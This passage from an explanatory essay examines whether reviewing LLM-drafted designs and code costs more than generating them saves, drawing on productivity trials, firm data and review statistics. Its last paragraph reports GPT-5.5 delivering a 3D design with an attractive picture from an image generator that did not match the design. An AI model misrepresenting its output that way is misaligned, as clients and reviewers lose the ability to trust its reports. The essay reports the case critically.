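The firm would lose some shared understanding too. When an R&D specialist and a commercial specialist write a proposal together, someone in each department knows the reasons behind it and has had a chance to object. One person with an LLM can write an equally balanced proposal that nobody in the other department has seen. An LLM could help the hospital analyst cover booking, nursing and billing in one draft, but the draft would still leave out the joint clinics unless somebody mentioned them.

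A firm could avoid much of this loss by having one person write the draft with AI and the other department check it, though the experiment didn't test this arrangement. Mollick also cautions that larger teams and longer projects might give different results.

### Using an LLM to organise expert review

Some researchers use an LLM to gather a group's opinions rather than to replace the group. In *IDEA2* (2026), Watkiss-Leek, Alharbi and colleagues describe a system for writing the competency questions that a finished ontology has to answer. An LLM drafts the questions from source documents and posts them on a shared online board. Experts vote to accept or reject each one and can explain their objections in comments. The LLM uses those comments to rewrite the rejected questions, and the experts vote again. They can also add their own questions.

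In one trial, four experts from Unilever reviewed 103 questions about a standard format for laboratory data. They accepted 98 in the first round and four more after rewriting. In another, three experts in cultural heritage judged rewritten versions of 23 questions that reviewers had rejected in an earlier study. They accepted 16 immediately, and six of the other seven after the LLM revised them using the experts' new comments. This suggests that specific criticism from experts helps an LLM correct its work.

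An acceptance rate of 95% could mean that the questions were excellent or that the experts were lenient. The Unilever experts spent an average of 23 minutes on the first round, or about 14 seconds per question, although Watkiss-Leek and colleagues also report an average of 35 seconds. The study didn't include deliberately faulty questions to test whether the experts would reject them.

The experts agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and they seldom objected to the same questions. Any two experts gave the same verdict about 90% of the time, but 93% of all the votes were to accept, and people voting at random in that proportion would agree about 88% of the time. Two measures of agreement designed for such lopsided votes gave much higher results because they count most of the shared acceptances as real agreement.

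If the objections were sound, the group had the independence that makes several reviewers worth having. But the system sends a question back only if it fails to win a majority, so with four voters, a single objection loses three to one and the question passes. At the hospital, the one person who knew about the joint clinics could vote against the doctor relation and lose to three colleagues who saw nothing wrong with it. Watkiss-Leek and colleagues recognise that majority voting can hide real ambiguity, and suggest sending disputed questions to a moderated discussion. They also warn that experts may tire when a project has more than 100 questions.

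## When reviewing costs more than generating saves

The four Unilever experts spent about an hour and a half in total on their first round of votes, which would be left out if only the LLM were timed. A generated draft saves time only if it reduces drafting time by more than it adds in checking, repairs and later cleanup.

### The full time account

For a design that an LLM drafts, the account has four entries:

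*prompting + review + repair of errors found + later cost of escaped errors*

The other side of the comparison is the time a person needs to make the design by hand, plus the later consequences of that person's errors. Leaving out those errors would bias the comparison against the LLM.

This example uses invented numbers. An analyst needs 240 minutes to draw a design model with 60 elements by hand and leaves one error. With an LLM, the analyst spends 10 minutes prompting and gets a draft with six errors. An error takes 8 minutes to repair during review, or 60 minutes later if the review misses it. A careful review takes 2.5 minutes per element and finds 80% of the errors, while skimming takes half a minute per element and finds 30%.

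| Minutes | By hand | LLM draft, careful review | LLM draft, skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing or prompting | 240 | 10 | 10 |
| Review | – | 150 | 30 |
| Repair of errors found | – | 38 | 14 |
| **Time until handover** | **240** | **198** | **54** |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 60 (1 error) | 72 (1.2 errors) | 252 (4.2 errors) |
| **Total** | **300** | **270** | **306** |

At handover, skimming appears to save 77% of the time, but it takes the longest of the three approaches in total. Careful review saves 17% at handover and 10% in total. A manager who measures time only up to handover will think the analyst who skims is more than three times as fast as the careful one.

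The result depends heavily on the assumption that an escaped error takes 60 minutes to fix, and few organisations know their own figure. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests calculating the figure at which the decision changes. In the example, skimming is quickest overall if an escaped error takes less than 48 minutes to fix, and careful review is quickest between 48 and 208 minutes. Above that, drawing by hand is quickest because it leaves slightly fewer errors, although a peer review of either version could change that. Lijo did the same calculation for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly, and found that the help saved time only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to undo.

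Review takes the careful analyst by far the most time, and a better LLM doesn't shorten it if the analyst still reads every element as carefully. Even with a flawless draft, the work would take 160 minutes, two-thirds of the time it takes by hand.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found the same limit when it estimated savings on 220 professional tasks. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times as fast as an expert. The speed advantage fell to 1.12 times once the paper added the time an expert needs to review that version and to redo the whole task if it wasn't better than the expert's, which happened 61% of the time. Assuming a full redo is harsh, because many of the losing versions were usable. Lijo recalculated the figure as if repairs took no time and got about 3.6 times. GPT-5 is out of date, but the 3.6 figure hardly depends on its quality, since an expert would still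 have to review a perfect LLM's work. Neither calculation includes errors that the reviewer misses.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the economic case for AI depends on how much checking costs compared with producing. Copying fields out of documents is slow but quick to check, so a tool saves money even if somebody reviews everything. A tool doesn't save money when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Design models contain some elements that are quick to check and others that are not. An analyst can spot a misspelt attribute in seconds, but has to ring the clinic to find out how many doctors a joint clinic needs, whether a person or an LLM drew that part of the model.

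### When an element is worth checking

The same account refines the earlier rule for a single element, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, in which *p* is the error rate, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if it escapes and *c* the cost of the check. The refinement is to add *r*, the cost of a repair during review. The expected costs are:

- without a check: *p* × *L*
- with a check: *c* + *p* × *d* × *r* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

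The check is worthwhile if its line is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*) > *c*

Catching an error doesn't save the whole of *L*, because somebody still has to repair it, so the loss avoided is *L* − *r*.

In the 60-element draft, *p* is 10% and the loss avoided is 52 minutes. A careful check avoids an average loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 52 = 4.2 minutes per element and takes 2.5 minutes. Skimming avoids 1.6 minutes and takes 0.5, so it also beats using the draft unread, which would bring the total to 370 minutes. Careful review is the only better option, because its 2 extra minutes per element avoid another 2.6 minutes of loss.

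The rule also applies to extra reviewers. A second careful reviewer working independently would take another 150 minutes and find about one of the 1.2 remaining errors, which would save about 50 minutes. That isn't worthwhile here, but it would be if catching an error saved more than about 164 minutes.

Averages hide the biggest time saving, which comes from checking only the elements where an error would waste the most time. Suppose that an error would waste 300 minutes in each of ten of the 60 elements, but only 12 minutes in each of the other 50. The average is still 60 minutes. An analyst who checks the ten carefully and ignores the rest ends with a total of 161 minutes, compared with 270 for checking everything. But the analyst has to identify those ten before finding out what is wrong with them.

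### Checking a better LLM

LLMs keep improving, and checking a system that is nearly always right may waste time. The table shows which choice takes the least time for each element at different error rates, with the same repair time and the same two ways of checking. The 200-hour column corresponds to the relation between patients and appointments in the hospital's database.

| Elements that are wrong | Escaped error costs 1 hour | Escaped error costs 10 hours | Escaped error costs 200 hours |
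|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Careful check | Careful check | Careful check |
| 5% | Skim | Careful check | Careful check |
| 1% | No check | Careful check | Careful check |
| 0.1% | No check | No check | Careful check |

The objection holds for elements that are quick to fix later. Once only 1% are wrong, it isn't worth spending 2.5 minutes checking one that would take an hour to fix. But elements that would take much longer to fix are still worth checking carefully, even when the LLM gets 999 in 1,000 right.

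Better drafts can also lead to more errors in the finished design, even if everybody behaves sensibly. If the 60-element draft had three errors instead of six, skimming would become the option with the lowest total time, counting each escaped error as 60 minutes. The total would fall from 270 to 173 minutes, but about 2.1 errors would escape instead of 1.2.

Lijo derives a more general version of this. Suppose that the chance of finding an error that is present rises steeply in the first minutes of checking and then levels off, as in the mathematics of searching for a lost ship. A sensible checker stops when the remaining chance of an error no longer justifies another minute. The level at which this happens depends on the costs, not on the draft's initial quality. With Lijo's example costs, a checker would spend about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10% chance of an error and less than a minute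 on one with a 1% chance, and in both cases 0.85% of drafts would go out wrong. A better LLM therefore reduces checking time but not the share of drafts that go out wrong, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo's simulations show that the exact result does not hold for search curves with other shapes.

Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, answered the objection in 2026 comments to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE). His firm had tried an AI system on the US exam for professional engineers, and it got about 70% right. Even if such systems reach 98%, he said, engineers shouldn't let them control a whole design, because it will be "that much harder to identify and correct the 2%".

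With careful review, finding one error takes about 31 minutes of checking when 10% of elements are wrong and 156 minutes when 2% are. On its own, this increase is an argument for checking less, because errors that take a long time to find are worth finding only if they do a lot of damage. In structural engineering they do, so Reynolds's conclusion is sound for his profession, but more because of the damage errors cause than because they are hard to find. If the remaining errors are also subtler, more rereading won't help much, and the engineer needs another kind of check, such as an independent calculation.

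The rule also requires users to know the error rate, which they can learn only by checking. Lijo uses the standard statistical result that if a checker finds no errors in n elements, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Leaving the one-hour elements unchecked makes sense if the error rate is below 3.2%, and showing that takes just over 90 elements without an error. For the 200-hour elements, the rate must be below about 0.014%, which takes more than 21,000 elements to show. A new LLM or a different kind of project could make the earlier checks irrelevant.

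Underestimating an LLM's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. With Lijo's figures, someone who believes that a fairly unreliable LLM makes a tenth of its actual errors saves about 12 minutes per draft as measured at handover, but loses about 34 when everything is counted. Someone who believes it makes ten times its actual errors loses only 7.

Lijo tested how a wrong estimate of the error rate affects an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, using a tool that looked up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. In one test, 30% of the briefs had a planted error. When the instructions gave that rate, no errors escaped. When they gave a rate of 3%, 29 of the 40 reviews included no lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. By the times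 in the instructions, the lower rate saved 21 minutes of lookups per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Adding a warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified didn't clearly help. The experiment covers a single LLM that was given these times in its instructions, so it is weak evidence about human reviewers. It is more relevant to firms that have one LLM check another.

### When a reviewer makes the draft worse

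Reviewers can change elements that were right as well as fix errors, a possibility the account so far has left out. Suppose a reviewer fixes 80% of wrong elements and spoils 1% of correct ones. If 10% of the draft is wrong, the review fixes 8 of every 100 elements and spoils about one. If only 1% is wrong, it fixes 0.8 and spoils 0.99, so the design ends up slightly worse and the review time is wasted.

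Experiments suggest that people often lower the quality of an AI's work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, but when the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46.

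One of these experiments used the same set-up for three tasks, two of which show the contrast. The AI alone was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, much as a reviewer does with an LLM's draft.

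*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, but the loss reappears in their newer analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, all reporting experiments with generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies now show the same pattern.

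These averages are a serious argument against having a person approve every element of a design. An LLM may well be better than a tired analyst at checking whether two diagrams match, and the analyst's changes could then make the design worse. But in many of the experiments the person and the AI judged the same image or text, whereas a nurse knows about the joint clinics and the LLM doesn't. The nurse is therefore a much better judge of that element, and combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the person was the better judge. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in other ways too.

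People in most of the experiments also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found tentative evidence of better results when participants found out whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Designers may be closer to the group without feedback, since a wrong relation can take months to cause trouble.

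### What a passed partial check proves

Few reviewers look closely at all 200 elements of a large design. Someone may check 20, find nothing wrong and approve the rest. Suppose that each element has the same chance *e* of being wrong, that errors are independent and that checks are perfect. After *k* of *n* elements pass, the chance that the whole design is free of errors is

(1 − *e*)^(*n* − *k*)

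Suppose a design has 200 elements, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an error. If a reviewer checks 20 of them and fixes every error there, the chance that the whole design is error-free rises from about 13% to about 16% (0.99^180). The reviewer would have to check 190 elements to raise it to 90%.

The check adds so little because, if errors are independent and the error rate is known, clean elements reveal nothing about the others. In practice the rate is uncertain, and 20 clean elements are some evidence that the LLM did well on this design. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, allow for this with Bayes' rule, which updates an earlier belief in the light of new evidence. The calculation has three steps:

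1. Before the check, let *g* be the chance that the design has no errors. Otherwise it has *f* errors somewhere among its *n* elements.
2. A reviewer checks *k* elements at random. A flawed design passes if the sample misses every error. The chance of that is *m* = C(*n* − *f*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.
3. After a pass, the chance that the design has no errors is *g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *m*).

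For 200 elements, two possible errors and 20 checks, *m* is 81%. If half of such designs are clean to begin with, a pass raises the chance that a design is clean from 50% to 55%. This is much higher than 16% mainly because the calculation started at 50% instead of 13%. In both cases, the 20 checks add only a few percentage points.

Padding a design with correct elements makes it more likely to pass review and makes a pass less informative. Bańka and Chudziak held the number of errors at two and the number of checks at five while increasing the design from 10 elements to 80. The share of flawed designs that passed rose from 22% to 88%, and the chance that a passed design was error-free fell from 82% to 53%. They confirmed this in simulations using sets of factual claims with known labels. The simulated checks were perfect, so the results support the arithmetic but don't show how well people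 check.

If an LLM adds 50 correct attributes to a diagram, a spot check of a fixed number of elements becomes less reliable. If a design has a 50% chance of being clean before review and otherwise contains two errors, a reviewer has to check 7 of 10 elements, 53 of 80 or 133 of 200 for a pass to mean a 90% chance that the design is clean.

Spot checks are much better at exposing bad drafts than at confirming good ones. A sample of 20 elements will contain at least one error about 88% of the time if 10% of the draft's elements are wrong, but only 18% of the time if 1% are wrong. Finding an error in a small sample is therefore good reason to send the whole draft back, while a clean sample is weak grounds for approving it.

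Real reviewers can do better than random sampling by first checking the elements where errors would do the most damage. Most designs also don't need to be free of errors, and the hospital can tolerate a minor one such as a wrong fax number.

### Why people use drafts that nobody has checked

When work takes less effort to generate, there is more of it to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) describes how this happened in science, where the effort of writing a paper used to keep out many weak ones. LLMs removed most of that effort without making papers much easier to check, and each reader who wants to be sure of a paper has to check it again. A design team faces a small version of this problem when an analyst brings five generated alternatives to a review that used to consider one.

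Jacky Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, explains why better AI may not remove the human work. Liang divides that work into specifying what is wanted, breaking the task into parts, checking the output and correcting it. Some decisions, such as those about the joint clinics, are "novel", meaning the AI can't predict what the person wants. If a fixed share of decisions is novel, doubling the size of the task roughly doubles the human effort, however capable the AI is. In Liang's simulations, a more capable AI cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task.

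Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. It might not hold if the AI learned enough during a task to stop asking. Software that did all the checking would reduce the human effort, but that effort would still grow with the task because people would have to specify what they want in each novel decision. Mathematics has a similar limit. Software already checks many proofs, but Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that people still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. In design terms, making verification easier does not remove the work of validation.

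*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases an economic theory on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification depends on an expert's pay and experience, and on how long mistakes take to show, none of which improves nearly as fast. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. In such cases, a firm gains by using unchecked output if its share of the expected damage is less than the cost of checking, and clients or the public bear the rest of the damage.

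The same incentive can exist inside a firm. Suppose that each missed error takes 60 minutes to repair, but the analyst with the 60-element draft spends only 10 of those minutes because programmers do most of the repairs. Using the draft unread then takes the analyst 70 minutes, skimming 96, careful review 210 and drawing by hand 250. Using it unread takes the analyst the least time, but it takes the firm the most, at 370 minutes in total. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that studies of AI productivity miss this extra work because they look at the person who produces the work and not at the colleagues, managers and clients who have to fix it.

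Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that even without automation bias, fully rational workers can hand over too much and check too little when their employer bears more of the loss. They also find that workers with almost equal checking skill can differ sharply, with one verifying the AI's work and another passing it on untouched. A better AI can lead some workers to stop checking altogether.

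Both theories assume that people harmed by errors can't easily hold those who skip checks responsible. A firm could weaken the incentive to skip checks by tracing missed errors to their source, but tracing also takes time. Catalini and colleagues also warn against having one AI check another, because both may miss the same errors.

Software developers and researchers call postponed checking "verification debt". LeadDev reports that Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, used the term for people's need to build their understanding of machine-written code during review, which is close to the cognitive debt described earlier. In the worked example, drawing by hand for 240 minutes would also have given the analyst a good knowledge of the design, a benefit the time account doesn't include.

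Celik and Al-Hashimi define the debt more narrowly, as the checking that remains before anyone can rely on a result. An unchecked idea that everybody treats as provisional creates no debt until another claim or decision depends on it. The hospital's draft can stay unchecked on a whiteboard for months without harm, but once programmers build a database on it, the missing second doctor takes days to add instead of seconds. They therefore recommend checking at "decision gates", just before the next stage depends on the work, where a named person either completes the outstanding checks or explicitly accepts the risk. Unlike a borrower, that person doesn't know the size of the debt, which is zero if the draft happens to be right.

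## Measured effects on productivity and review work

Software is the easiest field in which to replace the invented numbers in a time account with real ones, because most software teams use a system that logs every proposed change to the code (a pull request), who reviewed it, how long approval took and whether anybody later undid it. In the largest recent study of such logs, firms finished somewhat more work after adopting AI coding agents (LLM-based tools that carry out a task over many steps). But the amount of code grew much more than the amount of finished work, and reviews took much longer.

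### METR's trials

The best-known trial comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers list 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

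Reviewing the AI's output explains only part of the lost time. On 44 tasks with usable screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that share would be about 11 minutes, so the task would still have taken 108 minutes with no review or cleanup. Some of the remaining lost time probably came from prompting, waiting and abandoned attempts, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer reported wasting at least an hour on a task before deleting everything and writing the code by hand.

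These developers seem to have checked carefully. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. They also knew their projects' code extremely well and worked to strict standards, which makes it harder for an LLM to save them time. Becker and colleagues thought people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might well save a lot of time.

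The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so the 19% figure is out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The following February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

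METR considers these figures very weak evidence and probably too low, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were often missing. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and more developers than before refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

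Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 14%.

Calling the estimate a lower bound assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. They may not always be able to, since the 2025 group was wrong about whether AI helped at all, but it would be hard to mistake a 20-hour task for a 2-hour one. Self-reports deserve more doubt. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, the median reported change in the value of their work due to AI was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR gave reasons to be sceptical of its size.

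METR has since tried a design that stops people from holding tasks back. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its research notes, describes a November 2026 pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up the same program, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Because everyone had an LLM, the pilot can measure how much a newer one helps compared with an older one, but not how much time AI saves compared with working without it.

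### More code than finished work

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Harvard economists Chen and Stratton studied whole firms instead of single tasks. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content.

Firms adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton measured how each firm changed after adoption and subtracted the change over the same months at firms that hadn't adopted yet or never did. This removes the effect of anything that hit all the firms alike, such as a slump in software. The comparison would mislead if firms tended to adopt AI just as they were about to speed up. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended heavily on how long legal approval, security checks and pilots took, and that these delays had little to do with a firm's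 growth.

The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. A version from November covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August. The software writer Woodruff (2026) reports the November version's figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. An issue in the table is a piece of work in a tracking system, such as adding text-message reminders to the hospital's booking software. It counts as finished once the code is in use.

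| After a firm adopted AI coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer reviews | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | More | +38.6% |
| Work spent on coding | – | −22.7% |
| Work spent on review | – | +43.4% |

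The November estimate of a 13.7% rise in finished issues is slightly above the 12% upper limit from the August data. The later data cover five more months, in which both the LLMs and people's use of them may have improved. Both versions show a large increase in code and a small one in finished work. Larger issues don't seem to explain the gap, because the predicted time to complete an average issue didn't change in the August version.

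Whether extra review cancels the time saved on coding depends on how much reviewing people did before. Suppose an engineer spent 20 hours a week coding and 5 reviewing, and the November percentages apply directly to those hours. Coding falls to 15.5 hours and review rises to 7.2. The extra review uses up almost half of the 4.5 hours saved, but the engineer still gains about 2.4 hours, and the firm finishes more issues. With these percentages, total hours would rise only if review already took up more than about a third of the combined time. Review therefore offsets a substantial part of the gain, but for most teams probably not all of it.

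*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* measures a similar loss among individual developers. In that paper, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 users of GitHub and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. These are the increases for people who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended:

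- lines of code, 17.3 times as many
- commits (saved sets of changes), 2.8 times
- pull requests, 2.5 times
- projects worked on, 1.5 times
- releases of finished software, 1.3 times

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. For a single stage, let *A* be the incoming code and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, output is

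(½ × *A*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Raising *A* to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and even an unlimited supply of code would increase it by only 26%. At that level, 20% more code adds less than 1% to output, while 20% more human effort adds about 19%.

Human effort in this formula includes deciding what to build and launching it as well as reviewing code, so review accounts for only some of the shortfall. Developers may also put more into each release. But the researchers found no sign of greater demand in four app marketplaces. Although people published more new apps there, total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks eventually.

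Counting code can therefore greatly overstate a productivity gain, but the gain can still be large after correcting for this. People at the AI company Anthropic merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In another METR research note, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

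### Whether review becomes a rubber stamp

In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, active review took 58.5% longer per pull request at the firms they studied. In the August version, reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This is the opposite of the quicker approvals and rarer comments we would expect if people approved generated code without reading it. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim days later after reading these results.

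Woodruff also concludes that review became more rigorous, but the figures don't establish this. Approval took longer partly because changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start. Review work rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so review work per line stayed about the same. This comparison of two separate estimates is rough, but it suggests that reviewers kept up with the extra code without reading each line more closely. Woodruff notes that firms paying to track their engineers may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

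Review at one company looks much more like rubber-stamping. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software firm whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm reached the target in the tenth month, when it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

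The table applies those shares to the growth in volume. Its figures are approximate, and the last column adds up to slightly more than 310 because of rounding.

| Human review | Of every 100 pull requests before | Of the 310 in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or discussed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but approvals without a comment tripled, and about nine times as many changes had no human review. Some reviewers who approved without commenting may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong. That seems unlikely to explain most of the increase, because each reviewer's load had doubled.

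The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of changes later undone fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures would miss code that works but is hard to maintain, or errors that take months to appear. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of popular public projects, similarly found that agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than people's. But developers may have given the agents easier, more clearly defined tasks, and some agents did much worse than others.

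Reviewers report less thorough work. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at Microsoft and interviewed 24 more. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Similarly, 42% felt more pressure to review quickly and 13% felt less. One interviewee said that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

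Only about 300 people answered each of these comparison questions, and the survey's overall response rate was 9%, so developers with complaints may be overrepresented. Reviewing less thoroughly than one wants is also very different from not reading at all, and the median respondent still spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. People who used AI to help with reviewing had at least as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't.

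Meta has a similar backlog. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the average change written by a person contained 105.9% more lines than a year earlier, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes. Together, these figures suggest that each developer submitted about three times as much code. The share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop.

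Meta now lets an automated system approve some changes without human review. These changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate, but the system selects low-risk changes, so this doesn't show that it reviews better than people. The system's reported reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change is impossible, because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data does not appear to rubber-stamp code. But the evidence also shows how a firm can drift towards doing so, especially when managers set a target for output and none for review. The incentive to rubber-stamp may grow. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. A manager could pursue the larger increase through smaller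 changes and better tests, or by approving more code unread, and the two approaches might look the same in the firm's records for some months.

### What people say costs them time

Surveys can pick up lost time that logs miss, such as an afternoon spent on code that nobody ever submitted. In a survey at one company, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) sorted 67 written answers about what had cost people time when they used AI agents. Some answers fitted several groups:

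- 49% described wrong or poor output, including output that looked right
- 24% described trouble with set-up, passwords, outages or usage limits
- 21% described the work of prompting and steering the agent
- 18% described the cost of verifying the output

These percentages are shares of a few dozen complaints, so the 18% for checking doesn't measure how much time people spend on it. The first group also includes hidden review work, because somebody had to discover that the output was wrong. The survey question about hours saved or lost through AI covered only the respondent's own tool and left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated work. A developer who saves three hours but adds two hours to a reviewer's work would therefore report a saving of three.

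In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written pull requests, 25.9% of respondents called low-effort submissions from newcomers a major problem, and others called them a minor issue.

A survey by the investment firm Madrona had similar results, but Madrona invests in technology companies and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In its report *On to the Next Bottleneck*, 57% of product and engineering leaders said that bottlenecks had shifted to code review queues, and 49% named unclear specifications or requirements. Most of these leaders (63%) relied mainly on anecdotes and team sentiment to judge AI's effect.

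Researchers measure productivity in very different ways. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures in the literature on AI coding assistants, and a typical study used five. Wittig found signs that the assistants can help, but no basis yet for a simple, general conclusion. A firm could truthfully report 44% more code or 13.7% more finished issues, depending on the measure it chose.

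### From code to design models

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, where generative AI is most advanced. Most architects in RIBA's survey also reported better productivity, but the 2025 METR trial showed how wrong such opinions can be. The general pattern probably carries over to design work, because a nurse has no more time to check a draft that was produced faster, but the reassuring results on quality carry over much less well.

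Code usually goes through automatic tests before a person reads it, and users report many of the bugs that remain, so a stable number of bug reports is decent evidence that software reviewers are keeping up. Class diagrams have neither safeguard. A wrong relation can go unnoticed for months, so a month without reported problems after a design review is almost no evidence that the design is right.

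Tests don't catch everything in code either. According to a March 2026 METR note, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark. A design reviewer has to find both the faults that tests would catch and the ones they would miss. In the hospital case, a test based on the one-sentence description would even confirm the one-doctor error.

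Physical design has some checks, such as simulation, but a polished image can mislead a reviewer who doesn't open the underlying file. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a case in which GPT-5.5 delivered a 3D design along with an attractive picture that came from an image generator instead of from the design. The centre also built an automated judge to decide whether a client would accept such work. The judge had been tuned on older LLMs and badly overrated the two newest ones, so the centre still relies on human judges.

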